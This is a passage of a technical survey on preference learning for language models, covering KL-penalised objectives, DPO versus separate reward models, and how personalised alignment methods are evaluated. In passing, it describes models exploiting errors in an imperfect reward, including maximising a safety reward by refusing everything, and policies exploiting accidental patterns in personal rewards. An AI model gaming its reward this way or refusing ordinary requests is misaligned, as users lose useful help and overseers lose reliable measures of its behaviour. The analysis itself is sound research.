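The abstract of Kang's paper ties both the online and offline rates to a condition called user diversity, but the offline theorem does not assume it. An incorrect shared representation can lead the learner to choose noticeably worse responses even when the users' weights are almost unchanged. User diversity requires every such representation to change the users' rewards by at least some fixed amount on average, so that their choices can reveal the mistake. The condition holds if the users' weight vectors span all the hidden qualities.

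Under Kang's online theorem, total regret stays bounded if the diversity assumption holds and, for a broad class of learners, grows at least logarithmically if it fails. The offline theorem doesn't need this assumption because compactness and the uniform margin already guarantee that any reward function with a positive gap predicts the users' choices measurably worse than the true one does (Lemma F.1, Appendix F).

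The proof is by contradiction. If wrong reward functions could fit arbitrarily well, compactness would give one that fits perfectly and still has a positive gap. But a reward function that fits perfectly gives the same reward difference as the true one between any two responses the reference policy can produce. It therefore has the same best responses, so its gap is zero.

Kang's Theorem E.14 proves that, under the same two conditions, diversity is equivalent to the property in Lemma F.1. The lemma proves that property from the two conditions alone, so diversity always holds when they do, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. The logarithmic lower bound therefore covers a case that cannot occur, and the claim that diversity is a necessary extra condition is vacuous in this setting.

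This is because the guarantee covers only users in the record, and a quality that none of them care about cannot change their best responses. If all the users are like A or B in the bereavement example, whose weights are exactly opposite, one combination of qualities is enough. Diversity matters when a new user cares about a different combination, as in the analysis by Park and colleagues, but Kang's theorems do not cover new users.

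### The KL-penalised objective

Developers of language models usually do not maximise expected reward alone. They also subtract a charge for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model before preference training. For one user, the penalised objective is

J_β(π) = J(π) − β E_{x∼ρ}[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|x) log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ). The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. From here on, β is the weight of this penalty. Xiong and colleagues call it η, and some other papers use β for its inverse.

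The penalised objective has an explicit optimum:

π_β(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp( r(x, a)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy increases the reference probabilities of responses with high rewards. It gives a positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, whereas the policy that maximises expected reward alone can always give the best response.

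Xiong and colleagues argue that this randomness is desirable because a language model should give varied and natural replies, and because a model that maximises an imperfect reward may exploit the reward's errors. They give the example of a safety reward that a model can maximise by refusing to answer anything. With the penalty, some of the loss in plain expected reward is therefore deliberate.

### From the penalised gap to the plain gap

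The penalised gap of a policy is J_β(π_β) − J_β(π). To relate it to the suboptimality gap, write each expected reward as the penalised objective plus the penalty:

J(π*) − J(π) = J_β(π*) − J_β(π) + β E[KL(π* ‖ π_ref)] − β E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Since π_β maximises J_β, replacing J_β(π*) with J_β(π_β) can only increase the right-hand side. The last KL divergence is never negative, so we can drop it. This gives

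SubOpt(π) ≤ [ J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) ] + β E[KL(π* ‖ π_ref)]

If π* always gives one best response, its KL divergence in each context is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference policy gives that response. With β = 0.1 and p = 1%, the extra term is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. Even if a learner solves the penalised problem perfectly, the guarantee is only that its plain gap is at most about 0.46.

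The true loss may be much smaller. Suppose two replies have rewards that differ by 1, and the reference policy gives the better one 1% of the time. The table describes the exact penalised optimum, whose penalised gap is zero.

| β | Probability of the better reply | Plain gap | Extra term in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.97 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.93 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
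| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.0045 | 0.46 |

The penalised optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better reply by e^{Δ/β}. With Δ = 1, this factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, which easily overcomes the reference policy's preference for the other reply, but about 7 at β = 0.5. A margin therefore helps here too, because it makes the loss from the penalty fall exponentially as β shrinks.

The bound is useless for long replies because the reference policy gives any one exact text a very small probability p. If a reply has 100 words or word pieces and the policy gives each one a probability of 50%, log(1/p) is about 69. With β = 0.1, the extra term β log(1/p) is about 6.9, but the gap in Liu and colleagues' model can't exceed 2.

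We can get a better bound by counting all the good replies together. Suppose replies within ε of the best reward have a total probability of q under the reference policy in every context. Instead of π*, compare the learned policy with one that samples from the reference policy but keeps only these good replies. Its expected reward is at most ε below the optimum and its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/q), so

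SubOpt(π) ≤ penalised gap + ε + β log(1/q)

If 10% of the reference model's replies are within 0.05 of the best, the last two terms add up to 0.28 at β = 0.1. The guarantee is useful when the reference model produces good replies fairly often, even if it almost never produces the best one.

### Faster rates for the penalised gap

Xiong and colleagues proved an offline bound for the KL-penalised objective with linear rewards. Their learner maximises the estimated reward minus the KL penalty and a penalty for uncertainty. With high probability, the learned policy's KL-penalised objective is below that of any comparison policy in the class by at most twice the comparison policy's uncertainty penalty. The bound has the same form as the pessimistic bound for the plain gap, and also falls as 1/√n if the mix of data stays the same as the dataset grows.

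Later analyses reached 1/n. They use the fact that the penalised gap is itself a KL divergence:

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) = β E[KL(π ‖ π_β)]

If the learner computes the penalised optimum for an estimated reward, a small error in the reward changes this KL divergence by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The penalised gap is roughly the variance of the reward error across responses, divided by 2β. Reward errors typically shrink as 1/√n, so the penalised gap shrinks roughly as 1/n. For example, suppose two replies have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, and β is 0.1. An error of 0.1 in their reward difference gives a penalised gap of 0.011, and an error of 0.05 gives 0.003.

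Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, trace how the assumptions became weaker. An analysis from 2024 proved the 1/n rate for records that cover all policies, and one from 2025 needed coverage of the optimal policy only. Wu and colleagues extend the second result to users who want to keep their choices private. Each user reports the true choice with probability α and the opposite choice otherwise. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound on the penalised gap is

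D² · e^B · log N / ( β (2α − 1)² n )

Here D² measures coverage of the penalised optimum, B is the largest possible reward, and N measures the size of the reward class. If a fraction α of the reports are true, random reporting reduces the effective number of comparisons from n to (2α − 1)²n. When 62% are true, 38,821 comparisons are equivalent to about 2,300 truthful ones. When all are true, the bound reduces to the earlier result without privacy.

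The fast rate applies only once n is large enough. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is the smaller of two terms, one proportional to 1/(βn) and the other to 1/√n. At a fixed level of privacy, the first term is smaller only when n exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/β². Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this threshold 100-fold.

The 1/n rate also does not carry over to the plain gap. Suppose the penalised gap is at most M/(βn) for some constant M, and the reference policy gives the best response with probability p. By the conversion above,

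SubOpt(π) ≤ M/(βn) + β log(1/p)

With a fixed β, more data shrinks the first term toward zero but not the second. A smaller β reduces the second term but increases the first. The best choice is β = √( M / (n log(1/p)) ), which gives a bound of 2√( M log(1/p) / n ). So even if M does not grow as β shrinks, the bound falls at the usual 1/√n rate.

### Training the policy without a separate reward model

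The formula for the penalised optimum also leads to a different way of learning. The usual procedure first fits a reward model and then adjusts the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) combines the two steps by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, a) = β log( π_β(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract two rewards. The BTL probability that the user prefers a to a′ is therefore σ(β·u), where u is the change in the log-odds of a over a′ when we move from the reference policy to π_β:

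u = log( π_β(a|x) / π_β(a′|x) ) − log( π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(a′|x) )

DPO replaces π_β with the policy it is training and adjusts that policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. The policy then also serves as the reward model, and the reward is β times its log-ratio to the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives two replies equally often, and the user picks the first in 73 of 100 comparisons. The estimated reward difference is 1, so with β = 1 the trained policy gives the first reply 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of the first reply are 10, so the policy gives it more than 99.99% of the time. Fitting a separate reward model and then optimising exactly gives the same two policies.

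More generally, if rewards are linear and the policy class contains exactly the penalised optima for those rewards, DPO and maximum likelihood estimation of the reward are the same problem in different notation. Their statistical error is then the same, so any difference in the suboptimality gap must come from the reward and policy classes, the treatment of missing data, or imperfect optimisation.

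Missing comparisons can be a serious problem for DPO. Suppose the user never compared a third reply with the other two. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two replies' probabilities, so a policy that gives the third reply 99% of the time can fit the comparisons perfectly, and they place no limit on its suboptimality gap. The comparisons don't determine a separate reward model's reward for the third reply either, but the second stage still combines the model's default reward with the KL penalty, which gives the reply a definite probability. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that DPO needs unlimited data covering all prompts and responses to be sure of converging to the optimum. They also derive a pessimistic version of DPO.

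### Confident choices and the shape of the loss

DPO can also move too far from the reference policy when the choices are unanimous. If the user compares two replies once and picks the first, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the second reply approaches zero. This happens for every positive β, so the KL penalty in the original objective does not prevent it. If a reward model limited reward differences to 2, the resulting policy would give the chosen reply only 88% of the time, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities.

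The curvature of the loss determines how precisely the policy can be estimated from the choices. For DPO, the curvature with respect to the implied reward difference is the slope of the sigmoid, which falls towards zero as the difference grows. A record therefore gives much less information about how far to move the policy once the policy already strongly favours one reply. The curvature with respect to the policy's log-odds has an extra factor of β², so when β is small, a modest error in the reward causes a large error in the policy. In the example with 73 choices out of 100, the standard error of the reward difference is about 0.23. At β = 0.1, the standard error of the log-odds is 2.3, so an error of that size changes the odds by a factor of about 10.

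A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, which prevents extreme policies. Suppose the learner fits β·u to 1/2 whenever the first reply wins and to −1/2 whenever it loses. One win then gives β·u = 0.5, and more wins without a loss leave it at 0.5. But the fitted value no longer estimates the BTL reward difference. With 73 wins out of 100, it is 0.23 instead of 1, so the policy moves less for the same β.

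### When one approach has a smaller gap

A separate reward model can need fewer comparisons than DPO when it has fewer parameters to estimate. Suppose there are 100 prompts with two replies each, and the longer reply has the same reward advantage in every prompt. A reward model that uses this fact estimates one weight, while a DPO policy with a separate adjustable probability for each prompt estimates 100. If the two replies are almost equally good, the variance of the estimated reward difference after n comparisons is about 4/n for the reward model and 400/n for DPO. The penalised gap is roughly proportional to this variance divided by β, so DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same gap.

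*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* analyses this trade-off for linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, up to normalisation. The gap depends on the dimension of the reward class for the two-stage approach, and on β and the dimension of the policy class for DPO. If the reward class does not contain the true reward, the two-stage approach has an additional error that more data cannot remove, whereas DPO's gap can still shrink with more data if the learner adjusts β appropriately. In the example with 100 prompts, this would favour DPO if users wanted long replies to some prompts and short replies to others, since a single weight on length could not express both preferences.

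A restricted policy class can reverse the advantage. Suppose the policy must choose between two reply styles with the same probabilities in every context. In 30% of contexts the first style is better by 3 units of reward, and in the other 70% the second is better by 1. The first style's average reward is higher by 0.2, but the user prefers the second in 53% of comparisons. This happens because the sigmoid flattens out at large reward differences, so the first style's 3-unit advantage counts for less.

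With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that uses both styles equally, DPO gives the first style 26% of the time. A learner that has an accurate reward model for each context and maximises the average reward directly gives the first style 88% of the time. DPO's gap to the best shared policy is about 0.15, and the other learner's is about 0.02. More comparisons would not reduce DPO's gap here, because the policy class cannot fit the choices in both kinds of context, and the compromise that best predicts those choices does not maximise expected reward.

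## Measuring the gap in experiments

Records of human choices do not contain the true rewards needed to calculate a suboptimality gap. Researchers therefore simulate users whose rewards they choose themselves, use reward models in place of users, or estimate the rewards of real annotators. They can calculate the gap exactly for simulated users, but can only estimate it when the choices come from real people.

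### Simulated users

Liu and colleagues tested their clustering algorithm, Off-C²PL, on 40 simulated users in eight clusters. Each cluster has a vector of 768 weights, and each user's weights equal the cluster's plus a little random noise. Every user makes 1,000 choices under the BTL model. The algorithm learns from between 100 and 1,000 of each user's choices, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

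The baselines also choose their policies pessimistically, but they use different people's comparisons. The table shows how much smaller Off-C²PL's gap was than each baseline's. The last column is from an experiment in which human annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts.

| Baseline | Comparisons it uses | Reduction, simulated users | Reduction, Reddit annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user | The test user's own | 3.39% | 86.2% |
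| Pooled | Everyone's | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Neighbour | Those of users with similar estimated weights | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| K-means | Those of the test user's K-means cluster | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| DBSCAN | Those of the test user's DBSCAN cluster | 89.1% | 80.1% |

K-means and DBSCAN are standard clustering methods. A 95.1% reduction means the pooled learner's gap was about 20 times as large as Off-C²PL's, while a 3.39% reduction means the per-user learner's gap was only 1.04 times as large. For simulated users, then, Off-C²PL's large advantage is over methods that pool users with different preferences. K-means was also at a disadvantage because the experimenters set its number of clusters to the square root of the number of users, or about six, so it had to merge some of the eight true clusters.

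The paper does not say which record size these percentages describe. It reports that the per-user learner was clearly worse with small records and became competitive only when it had more than 80% of the comparisons, so the 3.39% probably describes the largest records. That would fit the theory, in which other people's data matter most for users with few comparisons.

The simulated choices are much more informative than the theory allows. The experimenters draw each feature difference from a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, so its length is typically about 28. The theory assumes a length of at most 2. For a user with weights of length 1, the typical reward difference in the experiments is about 1 before any adjustment for noise. A feature difference of length 2 in a random direction would give a typical reward difference of only 0.07, and the user's choices would be close to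 coin flips.

Even with such informative data, the theorem's clustering rule would connect no users. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a user with 1,000 of these comparisons has a confidence radius of about 72, so the rule can connect two users only if the threshold γ̂ exceeds about 144, far above the largest possible difference of 2. Without connections, Off-C²PL is the same as the per-user baseline. Its advantage over the baseline must therefore come from smaller radii than the theorem uses, or from a threshold so high that the theorem's bound is useless.

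Liu and colleagues also varied the threshold and found that an intermediate value gives the smallest gap. Under the algorithm's connection rule, a larger threshold connects more users, so values that are too large merge unrelated users and values that are too small prevent pooling within the true clusters. Their explanation reverses these effects, saying that "overly small values merge unrelated users". A developer who followed it would adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

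In a third test on simulated users, the record size was fixed and the number of features ranged from 100 to 800. Every method's gap grew with the number of features, and Off-C²PL's grew most slowly.

Lee and colleagues also used simulated users to test LoCo-RLHF, which predicts a user's weights from user features using a low-rank matrix. Their main simulations have 20 user features, ten actions and 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, with 20 repetitions. One baseline estimates the full matrix and picks the action with the highest estimated reward. The other applies the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues to the same full matrix.

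The experimenters made coverage worse by increasing the share of comparisons that involved the same two actions. All three gaps grew, the greedy baseline did worst throughout, and the low-rank method's lead widened. In another test, they varied the true rank of the matrix. The low-rank method's gap was almost zero at rank 1, and its lead shrank as the rank rose to 5.

The rank-1 result is less impressive than it looks, because the policy needs only the sign of one user feature to act optimally. Under the formula that generates the matrix, nine of the ten actions have the same reward for any given user at rank 1, and the tenth has a reward of zero. The context doesn't affect the reward at any rank, because all the weights on context features are zero.

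The version of LoCo-RLHF in these experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem requires separate data for finding the subspace and for measuring uncertainty, but Lee and colleagues found that using all the data for both gave a smaller gap, so they did this in their other experiments. They also tried three sizes of the uncertainty penalty and kept the middle one because it gave the smallest gap. An offline learner could not be tuned this way, because its gap would be unknown.

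### Reward models in place of users

Simulated actions have no content, so Lee and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, a benchmark that Zollo and colleagues released in 2024. It has 9,402 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. Eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, answered each prompt, and ten reward models scored every answer.

Lee and colleagues standardised the ten reward models' scores and used them as the feature vector φ(x, a), rather than treating each reward model as a user. They then drew user features z at random and built a low-rank matrix Θ with the formula from their simulations. A simulated user's reward for an answer is therefore a weighted sum of that answer's ten standardised scores, with weights that depend on z. For each training prompt, they picked two of the eight answers at random and simulated a choice between them under the BTL model.

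Since the experimenters know Θ, they can calculate the reward of all eight answers to a test prompt and find the best one. The gap is the average, over test prompts and simulated users, of

max_a zᵀΘφ(x, a) − zᵀΘφ(x, π(z, x))

The baselines are the same as in the simulations. The low-rank method had the smallest gap at every rank tested, though the paper shows the results only as plots. When the experimenters added meaningless features to the ten scores, the baselines got worse and the low-rank method stayed stable. One would expect this from the parameter counts, because with 20 user features, each extra answer feature adds 20 entries to the full matrix but only three parameters to a matrix of rank 3.

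PersonalLLM makes the test more realistic in one respect, because the answers are real texts that differ in quality. But the preferences are still artificial and have the low-rank structure that the method assumes. They also vary less than a rank of 3 suggests. If user features are independent and equally variable, the formula's weights on the ten scores rise and fall together from user to user, and even the least correlated pair has a correlation of 0.94.

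At rank 1, all ten scores have the same weight, so users can disagree only about whether high scores are good and how much they matter. If the user features range from −1 to 1, as in the simulations, half of the users prefer the answers with the lowest total score, though few real people would. The test also leaves out users who care about something that none of the ten reward models measures, because the learner's features are exactly the quantities that determine the reward.

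### Human annotators

To test Off-C²PL on real preferences, Liu and colleagues selected the 42 annotators who had each made more than 1,000 judgements of the Reddit summaries, and sampled 1,000 from each. They report that Off-C²PL's gap was close to zero with only about 400 comparisons per user, and that no baseline matched it.

The per-user baseline did much worse here than in the simulation, with a gap about seven times as large as Off-C²PL's. The pooled baseline's gap was about six times as large, so using everyone's comparisons was slightly better than using only the test user's. This suggests that the annotators agree with each other more than the simulated clusters do.

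However, nobody knows these annotators' true rewards. Liu and colleagues therefore fitted a reward to "the full dataset" by maximum likelihood and treated the best policy under that reward as optimal. Write θ_ref for the fitted weights and π_ref for the policy. The measured gap is then

θ_ref · (φ̄(π_ref) − φ̄(π))

where φ̄ is again a policy's average feature vector. If this is zero, π picks the same actions as π_ref in almost every context, apart from ties. Its true gap is therefore the same as that of π_ref, which is unknown. A measured gap of zero shows that more of the same data would not have changed the policy's choices. It does not show that the annotators are satisfied with them.

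For example, suppose a user's reward is 0.2 higher for one summary than for another, and the full record contains 25 comparisons of the two. There is a 31% chance that the user picks the worse summary in most of them. In that case, a reward fitted to those choices ranks the worse summary first. A learner that picks the worse summary has a measured gap of zero for this pair despite a true loss of 0.2, and a learner that picks the better one appears to have made a mistake.

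The learner's data probably overlap with the data used to fit the reference. If chance variation in the shared choices causes the same error in both, the measured gap does not reflect that error. Fitting the reference to comparisons not used to train any learner would avoid this problem, though the reference would still be an estimate.

The paper also does not specify whether there is one reference for each annotator or one for everybody, though the definition of the gap requires one per annotator. With a single reference, the measured gap would show how close a policy is to a shared policy, not to the annotator's own best policy. The pooled baseline should then have come close to the reference as its record grew, which is hard to reconcile with its gap being six times that of Off-C²PL.

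The results would be similarly puzzling if the reference came from separate fits to the same 1,000 comparisons, because the per-user baseline should then have approached it. They are easier to explain if each annotator's reference used all of that person's judgements (more than 18,000 in one case), or if the percentages are for small records. Pessimism could also have kept the baselines from matching a reference policy that ignores uncertainty.

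A separate fit to 1,000 comparisons would be a poor reference in any case. If the feature differences have no special structure and there are fewer than twice as many comparisons as features, some weight vector can almost always reproduce every choice, even if the user flipped a coin each time. With 768 features, that limit is 1,536 comparisons. There would then be no finite maximum likelihood estimate, and the measured gap would depend on when the experimenter stopped the fit.

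Liu and colleagues compressed the 768 features to as few as 100, keeping the directions in which the texts vary most, and found no clear trend in the gap, so fewer features might be enough. This could help explain why small gaps appear at sample sizes where the theoretical bound is uninformative. But with C = 1 and K = 1, as before, using 100 features lowers the bound for 1,000 comparisons from 8.3 to about 3.0, which is still above the largest possible gap of 2.

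On the Reddit data, the version of the algorithm that asks the user extra questions had a gap 87.6% smaller than that of the method of Das and colleagues, which had no offline data. On simulated users, the gap was 58.7% smaller. Part of this advantage comes from the offline data, so the earlier comparison with randomly chosen questions is a better test of the choice of questions.

### Predicting held-out choices

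Most studies with real people set aside some of the comparisons and check how often the learned reward ranks the chosen response higher, but do not estimate a gap. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) reports this test for 21 annotators of the Reddit summaries, using the clustering approach of Park and colleagues. A single reward model ranked 52.1% of the held-out pairs correctly, and separate models for two groups of annotators scored 53.2% and 52.7%.

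The paper calls these figures win rates, although no policy wrote summaries and nobody compared one policy's output with another's. It does not report the single model's accuracy on each group, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference of about one percentage point is due to personalisation. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This does not contradict the near-zero gap that Liu and colleagues report for the same kind of data, because the methods and standards of comparison differ. Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward predicts people's choices, while the measured gap is how far a policy falls short of the best one under a reward fitted to such choices. If the fitted reward predicts people's choices poorly, a policy can have no gap and still be useless to them.

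Held-out accuracy is hard to interpret on its own because people's choices are noisy. In the bereavement example, even user A's true reward would predict only 73% of A's choices. If the two replies' rewards differed by 0.2, it would predict only 55%. An accuracy of 55% could therefore mean that the reward model is bad or that the two replies are almost equally good.

*Personalized RewardBench* has less of this problem because its reference method for judging the pairs is almost perfectly accurate. In April 2026, the best model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Larger models did not always score higher; in one family, the version with 7 billion parameters beat the one with 20 billion in all three domains.

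### From a better reward to better output

A more accurate reward is useful only if it leads to better responses. Rezk, Pan and colleagues tested whether it does in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025). They used one language model for everybody and steered its writing with a personal reward, which avoids training a separate model for each user. At each step, the language model generates several likely next words or word pieces. The system adds a multiple of each candidate's reward to the logarithm of its probability, then picks the candidate with the highest total.

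They first checked whether the combined score still ranks a user's preferred responses higher, and called the result "policy accuracy". On a version of the Reddit data with simple differences in style, one personalised method had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50–55%. For another, the figures were 83% and 81%. Across methods, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked in the same order on both.

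Personalisation did not always improve the reward either. On the full test set from PRISM, where people rated replies to their own prompts, a single reward model for everyone predicted 64.5% of new users' choices, while the best personalised method predicted 62.7%.

To evaluate the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of research abstracts and their titles. In each pair of titles, the preferred one is the researcher's own, and the rejected one comes from a paper with a similar abstract. The test measures how similar the system's title is to the researcher's. The table shows results for the largest language model, with 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in words, and the "self-judged win rate" is how often a method's own reward model scored its output higher than the unsteered language model's.

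| Method | Personalised? | Reward accuracy | Self-judged win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global RM | No | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| GenARM | No | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRE | Yes | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| PReF | Yes | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | Yes | 43.6% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Unsteered model | No | – | – | 45.5 |
| Examples in the prompt | Yes | – | – | 48.9 |

Global RM and LoRE differ by 19 points in reward accuracy, but the titles generated with them match the researchers' own titles equally well. Titles steered by GenARM's reward model almost always won when that same model scored them, yet they were slightly further from the researchers' titles than the unsteered model's were. This kind of win rate is circular because the same reward model steers the writing and scores it, so any error in the reward that the steering exploits also affects the score.

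The best method in the table finds relevant examples of the user's past preferences and puts them in the prompt, without a reward model. It worked best for language models with at least 3 billion parameters. With the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), it scored slightly below no personalisation.

Across nine methods, reward accuracy had a rank correlation of between −0.11 and −0.15 with ROUGE-1, depending on the size of the language model. Rezk and colleagues conclude that no standard measure predicts output quality, but the evidence is weaker than that. With only nine methods, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.27 in either direction. The result therefore makes a strong relationship unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. VPL, for example, had both the lowest reward accuracy and the lowest ROUGE-1, though its ROUGE-1 varied widely between training runs.

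The poor results may also be partly due to the steering method, which has to score unfinished text, while most reward models learn from complete responses. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GenARM's reward model is designed to score text piece by piece and did no better. The experiment did not test using the same rewards to train a policy for each user or to choose from a short list of complete responses.

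ROUGE-1 doesn't measure the suboptimality gap either, because it treats the researcher's own title as the ideal, and the researcher might have liked a differently worded title as much or more. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the reward model under test.

Earlier work on reward models meant for all users was more encouraging. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) tested many reward models on a cleaned version of the HH dataset and found that better ones produced better-aligned language models. More recent papers are closer to Rezk and colleagues' view. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites research showing that a reward model can be accurate on familiar data and still give poor results when a policy optimises it.

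*One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests that personal rewards could be especially vulnerable to exploitation because a reward learned from one person's few, similar choices is more likely to fit accidental patterns in them. A policy that maximises this reward can exploit those patterns without giving the person what they want.
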